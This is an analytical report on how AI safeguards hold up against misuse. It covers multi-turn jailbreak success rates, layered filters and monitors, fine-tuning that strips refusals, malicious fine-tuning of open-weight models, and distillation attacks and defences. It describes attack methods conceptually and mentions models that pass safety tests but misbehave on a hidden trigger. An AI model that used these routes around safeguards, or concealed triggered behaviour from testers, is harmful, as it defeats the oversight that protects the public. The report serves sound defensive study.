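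Across the 24 models in Gray Swan's public contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such a contest brings in many attackers with different ideas, whereas FAR.AI's expert-guided search relied on one person's experience.

Tests by the networking company Cisco on 15 somewhat older models show that success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker can continue the conversation. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.2% and 11.2%. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in longer conversations. On one version of Grok, turning on the reasoning mode lowered the success rate of attacks over several messages by 45 percentage points. A customer who uses the same model with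 a different setting may therefore have much weaker safeguards than the published figure suggests.

### Layered defences

The models that did best in these tests combine refusal training with filters and monitoring, and an attacker has to get past every layer with the same input. OpenAI's version of refusal training, "deliberative alignment", teaches models to reason about their rules before they answer. Some monitors check the model's reasoning trace or internal activity, which may reveal that the model is about to comply even when the visible answer looks harmless.

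If two layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, together they miss one in a hundred. Layers that tend to miss the same attacks give much less protection.

OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 81% of FAR.AI's undisguised technical requests in biology and in cyber before the model answered, but only 3% in chemistry and 6% in explosives. FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak in chemistry or explosives, so other safeguards, such as the model's own refusals, must have stopped the attacks there.

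The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes tests of several versions of a later OpenAI model, some with safeguards switched off. An early version without the biological filters rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, while the versions with full safeguards always refused them. The filters would therefore have hidden the failure of the model's own refusals from ordinary users. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that benchmark even without the filters.

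Layers of defense can block honest users' harmless requests. FAR.AI's 360 requests don't measure this, because all of them are harmful, and a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Models can refuse many benign questions. SecureBio regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign, on models from ten developers. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026, and about 57% in early November. Some of these benign prompts are on topics close to the boundary of what is hazardous, so the model probably refuses a much smaller share of everyday biology questions, but students and researchers do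 ask about such topics. The sudden jump also shows that a model's safeguards can change after its release, so a jailbreak test's results apply only to the safeguards in place on the day of the test.

Filters also use computing power on every exchange, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity can use less computing power than a second model that reads the text, because it reuses calculations the monitored model has already done. Timm and colleagues present their recommended layers as a low-cost way to meet the standard but give no cost figure.

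### The quality of jailbroken answers

A jailbreak might get an answer from a model but make that answer worse, because attackers often wrap a request in so much distraction or disguise that the model handles the task less well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Judging instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise and is hard to do objectively, so they used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They trained or instructed models to refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers.

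The jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*)/*B*, where *B* is the model's accuracy without the added refusals and *J* is the accuracy of the answers it gives when jailbroken. A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 60% right when jailbroken has a tax of one third. Refusals don't count towards *J*, so the tax measures how accurate the answers are, separately from how often the attacker gets one.

In tests of eight types of jailbreak, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, some barely reduced the models' accuracy, while others that were about as good at getting past refusals reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A count of successful jailbreaks could therefore greatly overstate what an attacker gained.

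Stronger models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Anthropic models and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, took most of the jailbreaks from experienced outside testers. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

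Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's filters, so an average over all of them is not quite what an attacker cares about. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. This agrees with the institute's earlier report that its universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

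The loss may be larger on longer tasks. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent on a task, and its average loss under a selection of jailbreaks was 40%. Timm and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which overstates its findings. The multiple-choice format may also hide some of the damage, because a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

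The tax therefore gives little protection against an attacker who needs facts or short explanations from a strong model. It could give substantial protection against one who needs the model to carry out a long project, though the evidence for that is one preliminary experiment. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### Failed searches and privileged testers

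FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model that it tested for comparison. The AI Security Institute did find one. According to the news site The Decoder, it took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version held up. FAR.AI's result therefore doesn't show whether the updates were working by the time of its test or its 1,500 candidates didn't include the right kind of attack.

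Official testers have advantages that most attackers lack. The institute's specialists work closely with the companies, as it explains in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. SecureBio could examine GPT-6.2 Astra with individual layers switched off, which makes it much easier to find the weak one. An outsider sees only a refusal and may lose the account after too many attempts. Neither expert hours nor API fees include the cost of replacing that account.

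In other ways the testers are worse off than attackers, who can keep working for months after the release. SecureBio had about 15 working days between first access and its final report, fewer than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and it received the launch candidates only a week before the end. Expert hours in a test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effort a real attack takes, and turning them into a level of risk requires further assumptions about who is attacking.

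The focus on universal jailbreaks overlooks attackers with one specific goal, who need a jailbreak only for that goal and could use one that fails FAR.AI's 75% threshold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes this point about high-risk domains, noting that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 days after its launch.

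### Jailbreaks that spread

Figures in hours and dollars measure the time and money needed to find a jailbreak, but using one that somebody else has found can take almost none of either. For the institute's 10-minute result, the expert only had to find and apply an attack that was already public. If a team spends seven hours on a new jailbreak and posts it online, the next thousand users can apply it without repeating that work.

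Developers can respond by blocking the published version of an attack. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public attacks they collected, because companies patch the exact wording of well-known ones. The ideas behind them often still worked on Grok and Gemini. A patch makes jailbreaking harder for people who copy and paste attacks, but does less against someone who understands why the attack worked. Davies reports that in two years of testing, every advance by the defenders led his team to develop more sophisticated attacks, and he expects determined adversaries to do the same.

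How much a jailbreak costs later users also depends on how soon the developer learns of it. According to AI Frontiers, outside researchers often have no way to report one. For a model with public weights, even an early report has limited value, because a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on that copy.

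## Experiments with fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service gives customers permission to change a model's weights. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, which a jailbreak has to get past every time. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tested how well companies' checks stop customers from misusing that permission.

### What the customer may change

To fine-tune a model, a customer uploads a file of sample requests, each with the answer the model should give, and the company trains a copy of its model on them. Most customers want this for ordinary tasks, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends it for classifying text, nuanced translation and answers in a fixed format. OpenAI opened its service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and within a year thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

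For each token of a sample answer, the training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave that token and calculates an error, −ln *p*. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The error is about 0.1 if *p* is 90% and about 4.6 if *p* is 1%, so training changes the weights most where the sample answers differ most from what the model would have written.

Developers teach models to refuse through training similar to fine-tuning, usually late in development, so a customer's examples can push the weights back toward compliance. A prompt can't do this because it doesn't change the weights.

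### The first experiments

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 on explicitly harmful examples. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, ten examples were enough to override many safeguards in both models, and the training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The altered models became more willing to help with many kinds of harmful requests, including those for malware and bomb-making instructions, although none of the examples covered those tasks.

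The researchers concluded that the training had removed a restriction on abilities the models already had, rather than teaching them anything new. The small number of examples supports this. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* warns customers that ten examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably, and recommends hundreds or thousands. That advice is good for teaching a model a task, but removing refusals evidently takes far fewer examples.

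GPT-4 was no harder to alter. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained it on 340 examples and then got harmful answers about 95% of the time. (RLHF is training based on human ratings, which companies use to teach refusals, among other things.)

These experiments date from an earlier period, when the services had few checks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and customers' fine-tuned versions of them.

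### The checks that providers added

Providers now use up to three checks on fine-tuning, which Egler and colleagues list as filtering the training data, testing the finished model and moderating its answers once it is in use.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes two safety checks. Before training starts, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any content exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks it if too many of its answers are harmful in the same four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds.

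OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories, as it explains in *Supervised fine-tuning*. A model that falls below the pass mark for any category can't be used, and the customer gets a message naming the failed categories. Honest customers need that information to fix their data, but attackers can also use it to learn what the check detected.

Neither company's list names biological weapons or cyberattacks, which dominate the jailbreak tests described above. OpenAI's list would presumably cover them under "illicit", a category that also includes shoplifting. Passing the tests shows that a fine-tuned model produces little ordinary objectionable content, but it is weaker evidence about rare, serious requests, which the tests may never have included. Egler and colleagues point out that a model can also behave well under testing and misbehave only when a request contains a trigger its customer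 knows about. Davies and colleagues' argument about filters that judge one item at a time also applies to the first and third checks, however accurate those checks become.

The checks sometimes stop honest customers too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis reported that the model had failed OpenAI's tests. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. The complaint shows that the result of a check can change while the customer's data stays the same, though one complaint can't show how common false alarms are.

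### The 2025 test of three companies' services

The most thorough public test of these checks dates from July 2025. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. Several of the researchers work at FAR.AI, which later published the jailbreak leaderboard. They tested nine models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini
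- Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which customers fine-tune through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models

OpenAI and Amazon screened for harmful fine-tuning, and the attack got past both. Google's Vertex AI service had no such screening.

The researchers then sent each altered model 60 harmful requests in six categories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. The combined score runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for the most useful. The strongest form of the attack scored close to 1 on nearly every model. A simpler form, closer to the 2023 experiments, scored only about 0.35 on GPT-4o. The added checks and better refusal training may therefore have weakened the older approach without stopping a more sophisticated one.

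Newer models were no harder to alter than their predecessors, and some were easier. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Fine-tuning a hosted model cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. The cost is close to Timm and colleagues' estimate for finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and neither figure includes the experts' time. For Claude and the OpenAI models, though, fine-tuning produced a permanently altered model, which could be used until the provider noticed and shut it down.

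The team tested four of the OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to find out whether the attack had damaged them. Three did about as well as before. GPT-4.1 mini did worse, as it also did after other kinds of fine-tuning.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that companies should treat the release of any tunable model as the release of an "evil twin", equally capable and willing to do anything. The evidence is strong for the twin's willingness but weaker for its equal capability, because the judge scored how convincing the answers were, not whether they were correct, and MMLU doesn't include long or practical tasks. They recommend that before releasing a tunable model, a developer test what it could do without any safeguards and show that even then it could not cause severe harm. This advice hardly changes if the twin is only nearly as capable.

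### OpenAI's withdrawal and the services that remain

OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer do so as of May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company also cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job.

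Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. It plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. The other models it lists for fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, were due to be retired in October 2026. Models trained through the self-serve platform will therefore be unavailable by mid-January 2027 unless a customer arranges dedicated capacity.

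OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the withdrawal. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026), by the technology writer Paul Sawers, quotes an email to developers in which the company said that newer models follow instructions much better, that fewer customers need fine-tuning, and that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster." The quoted passages don't mention misuse, and the timing of the withdrawal, ten months after Murphy and colleagues' study, is not evidence that the study caused it.

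Whatever the motive, the closure reduces effective access. An attacker who opens a new OpenAI account today can't use it to fine-tune models. They would need the account of an organisation that already uses the fine-tuning service, and after January 6 that won't work either.

But Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) announced in *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* that current customers could keep training both models there. In May, Microsoft's list of models available for fine-tuning also included the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and, for invited customers, GPT-5. Sawers reported the same month that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and that Amazon still offered it for Claude.

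These offers differ greatly in how capable a model the customer may alter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight companies in late 2025:

| Company | Leading model at the time | Hosted models open to fine-tuning | Models with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | None listed |
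| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 families, including 2.5 Pro | Gemma family |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | Llama 4 Maverick |
| xAI | Grok 4 | None listed | Grok 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None listed | Its leading models |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | None listed | GLM-4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | None listed | Qwen3 family, without Qwen3-Max |

Anthropic limited the damage that fine-tuning could do by offering only Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model. An attacker who removed its refusals in late 2025 would have had a much weaker model than Anthropic's chat model at the time. Google took more risk by letting customers fine-tune its leading model.

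The institute lists safety mitigations as in place for Google's service, where Murphy and colleagues had found no screening a few months earlier. Google may have added some since then. But the institute's link leads to a guide to safety settings for the Gemini API, a separate interface from Vertex AI, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the two behave quite differently. Their results are good evidence about the services as they were in mid-2025, but don't show how well the checks on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Microsoft's GPT-5 preview work. Providers publish the pass marks and categories for their checks, but not the share of attacks the checks catch.

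### Models that anyone may retrain

When a model's weights are public, no provider can screen the training data or block the result. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards, which survive retraining, in any of the open models it listed. Researchers have proposed many designs for such safeguards, but Murphy and colleagues report that none has proved robust. They fine-tuned two small open models, with about eight billion parameters each, in an average of 15 minutes per job on H100 processors.

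Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. In 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reports. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, which the US standards agency NIST describes as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, scored 24%.

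The strongest comparison models gained full control over code execution in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while K3 did so in none. However, the testers had switched off the safeguards that the American closed models have when the public uses them. K3's score is therefore close to what an attacker can use, while the closed models' scores are an upper limit that an ordinary customer shouldn't be able to reach.

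### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on refusals, but it can try to find out what attackers could do with the model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it tools such as web browsing. They then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

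The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test is more useful than one that only checks whether safeguards hold, because it estimates how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Murphy and colleagues' attack removed refusals and left the model's abilities roughly unchanged, whereas OpenAI also tried to increase the dangerous abilities, as a well-funded attacker might. Few attackers have OpenAI's staff and computers, so in that respect the test was demanding. But attackers can retrain published weights years later, using newer methods and tools, so a result from 2025 estimates the worst case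 without guaranteeing an upper limit. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, which is a reason for outside teams to repeat such tests.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. It launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

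Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the older K3.

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but about five sixths of the improvement over K3 remained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, including large amounts of coding practice. Someone who is good at writing and debugging software already has many of the skills needed to find and exploit its flaws, and the same seems true of models. A developer who wanted to remove most of the hacking ability this way might have to give up much of the coding ability that customers want.

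An attacker could also use a different open model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than the released Kimi model. The cuts therefore reduced what the NTIA calls the marginal risk of the release, perhaps to very little on this one test, but they did not reduce what an attacker could get from open models in general.

Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing refusals, because the attacker has to supply the material. How much harder it would be for K3.1 Pro is unknown. The 81% figure is for the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker could train it further on the kind of material that the company left out. The model has nearly three trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the Llama model whose hardware costs Solaiman and colleagues estimated, so retraining it would be beyond most individuals, but a criminal group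 or a state could rent the machines. A malicious fine-tuning test like OpenAI's, run on both the cut and the uncut versions, would show how much of the 9.5-point difference remains after fine-tuning and how much it costs to erase.

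## Experiments on training a model from another model's outputs

An attacker who cannot fine-tune a model or obtain its weights can still train a different model on its answers. Researchers can study this copying under controlled conditions, because they can choose both models and measure what one learns from the other.

### Teachers, students and graders

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers a collection of prompts, and whoever is training a weaker model (the student) saves each prompt with its answer. They then train the student on these pairs as a fine-tuning service would, with the teacher's answers in place of the customer's examples.

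In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces the word "distillation" to a more demanding technique from 2015, in which the student model learns to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution. Commercial APIs don't return enough information for that. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, the student's trainers see only the word the teacher picked.

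A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes many answers to the same question, and training makes the good ones more likely. The student therefore learns from its own answers and gets only grades from the teacher. A simple program can check a sum or run code, but judging an essay or a plan requires a person or a strong model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

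### The value of reasoning traces

One problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is to work out how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. A student model trained only on the answer, 999,000, gets little help with the next problem. A reasoning trace would also show that a year has three four-month periods, so he drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. The student can learn those steps and use them on other problems.

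OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually hide the full trace and show users a summary. Anthropic has measured how this affects copying. Xu (许) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. With summarised traces, the score was 71.8%.

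Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6%, according to the system card figure reported in Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. If the tests were comparable, the student trained on full traces ended about 8 points behind its teacher, and the one trained on summaries about 17 points behind. Xu's article doesn't name the student or give its score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries. The gain would be very small if the student started at 70% but large if it started at 40%.

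### Style and ability

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether training a model on another model's outputs passed on abilities or only style. Small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers sounded so much like ChatGPT that people rated them almost as highly. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then tested models trained this way on knowledge and problem-solving, and found little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover. Others replied that models would learn more from step-by-step explanations than from short answers.

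Experiments with reasoning traces have since shown gains on problems with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) used 10,000 prompts and trained a student model only on traces from the open model Qwen3-14B that led to correct answers. The student's score rose from 71.0% to 75.8% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and from 15.8% to 19.0% on a coding benchmark. On the AIME, a difficult American school contest, it rose from 8.9% to 14.4% on the 2024 problems and from 2.2% to 13.3% on the 2025 problems. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 2025 gain amounts to about three more correct answers.

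A student model can still end up far behind its teacher. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on traces from a seven-billion-parameter model. The student scored 57% on GSM8K, compared with 87% for the teacher, and 15% on the harder MATH benchmark, compared with 62%.

A small student may lack the capacity to follow a larger teacher, but the gap can be narrower or even reversed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites DeepSeek's 2025 work as evidence that distilled models can match and at times surpass their teachers. Lambert points to a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation inside Anthropic. But a developer distilling its own model has the full traces and probabilities, which a rival usually lacks.

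### What reinforcement learning adds

These scores describe a student that stops training after distillation. A company building a competitive model would continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same maths questions, using students from several model families. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in all but one case. For the smaller students, with up to three billion parameters, the researchers also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which worked best.

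They explain the result by measuring how often a student solves a problem at least once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries. Distillation increased the range of problems that students could solve occasionally. Reinforcement learning, which needs some correct answers to reward, then made those successes more frequent.

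So in these experiments the student learned more than style, but part of the benefit appeared only after further training. Testing the student right after distillation would therefore understate the benefit to a copier who can afford to train it further.

### Safeguards and dangerous abilities

A student model can't inherit filters, account checks or monitoring, because they are not part of the teacher model. It could learn to refuse requests if its training data contained refusals, but someone collecting useful answers has a strong reason to discard refusals.

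Deliberately copying a teacher's safe behaviour can also fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, against which only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, and the students became less safe. The paper suggests that small flaws in the teacher grow in the student, and that further training can weaken the student's existing safety training.

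Unsafe habits can pass through data that looks clean. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from the filtered outputs of an unsafe teacher model. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another it was 20 points higher than in a control group, though results varied a lot between training runs. The students' general abilities stayed about the same, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the problem. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) also found that weakened safety can spread through harmless-looking data, and warns especially about students that share a base architecture with their teacher. That warning applies more to a company distilling its own models than to a rival copying Claude.

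A developer can block answers about weapons, but training on answers about permitted subjects might still make a student model better at forbidden ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own research found that a model distilled from a leading one "can help achieve dangerous capabilities", including in biology and cybersecurity, even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning ability, which improves its performance on nearly every task.

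This finding is plausible, and companies also expect training in mathematics and code to help in other areas. But the September report doesn't name the student model or give the number of exchanges, the test or the score behind it. The report says only that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and work as an agent with fewer exchanges than the copying campaigns had collected. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether the gain in biology was large enough to matter, or whether the same student would have gained as much from an open model's traces. Training data with "little" about biology could also include a few very useful exchanges on the subject.

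*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) supports part of the claim. It reports that training an open model on a leading model's harmless-looking chemistry answers made the open model better at harmful chemistry. Because the answers and the harmful tasks were both about chemistry, the result doesn't show whether training on exchanges about an unrelated subject, such as programming, would make a model better at biology. But it does show that attackers can still use a model's outputs to train harmful abilities into another model even if a filter correctly blocks every harmful answer. Davies and colleagues made a similar argument about fine-tuning services.

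### Defences that change the output

A developer can try to make its model's outputs less useful for training other models while keeping them useful to customers. Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, does this as the model generates text. It estimates how much each possible next token would help train a stand-in for the attacker's model, and makes the developer's model less likely to choose the most helpful ones.

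Those estimates take a lot of computing, so Allouah and colleagues propose a method that needs less, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker stand-in. If the teacher gives a token probability *t* and the stand-in gives it *s*, the new probability is proportional to *t*^(1−γ) · *s*^γ, where γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, the stand-in gives them 20% and 80%, and γ is 0.5. The mixture then gives each word 50%. If both models give the words 80% and 20%, nothing changes. The defence therefore acts mostly where the teacher is better than the stand-in, which is also where customers benefit from using the teacher.

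Allouah and colleagues tested both methods against a student that trained on all the traces equally and one that gave more weight to the useful ones:

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all traces equally | Selective student | Time to generate an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
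| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, no defence | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of both the selective student and the teacher by about 5 points. It also nearly tripled the time to generate an answer. Few paying customers would accept a model that much slower and less accurate. The selective student was also a weak attacker, since it could not choose new prompts or rewrite the traces.

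Further training weakens the defence more. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered traces at first did worse than a student trained on unaltered traces, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, because the teacher itself performed very badly at that setting.

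Altered traces can also be unpleasant to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows antidistillation sampling producing malformed fragments and reasoning that switches between languages. *Hiding in Plain Sight* quotes a defended trace containing "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Product-of-Experts did better, producing traces that a grading model rated easier to check.

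Other methods edit a trace after the teacher has written it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports cutting student accuracy by up to 61.3%, but Allouah and colleagues found that this approach could seriously reduce trace quality. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer accurate by editing only the reasoning, and reports that stronger protection generally tends to lower accuracy or make the language less natural. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the traces and reports that an older paraphrasing program could not undo the damage to the student. As far as Javaheri and colleagues know, all work before theirs evaluated defences straight after distillation, so effects as large as the 61.3% drop may not last through a full training process.

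### Summaries and hidden reasoning

In practice, companies use summaries as their defence, and these fail in a similar way. Javaheri and colleagues trained small student models on what the APIs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return to any customer, with some processing, and compared them with students trained on the full hidden traces. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed about equally well. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Javaheri and colleagues expect the same result for Google's Gemini, for which they had no full traces to compare.

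Javaheri and colleagues include the evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report among those that test students after distillation but not after further training. If Anthropic tested its Opus 4.8 students only at that point, the 8.6-point advantage of full traces might shrink with further training. It might also persist. The Oxford and Tübingen team studied only mathematics, with students of up to three billion parameters, and long programming tasks may depend more on details that a summary leaves out.

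Summaries can also make answers harder for honest users to check. *Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that they can introduce errors and obscure key steps. A developer could remove still more information, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a rival who wants to train on it. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that no defence that treats each answer separately is likely to stop distillation, and recommend looking for patterns across many requests.

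In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. The figure comes from a live service, so it covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect. A 90% cut in reasoning tokens also need not mean a 90% cut in what a student model learns, since a distiller who loses the full reasoning traces may still have the summaries.

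The new measures include classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, limits on accounts that keep trying, and a restriction on editing earlier parts of a conversation. Xu reports that the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, or fewer than 1,000 per million. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24. Some developers also had to update their software. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

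An earlier measure was harder on honest users because they could not see it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic degraded the model's answers to requests that looked like distillation. Researchers objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026), the company apologised in June and began routing such requests visibly to Opus 4.8. Honest researchers can therefore discard the affected results, but distillers can also see which requests to change.

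### How much distillation explains

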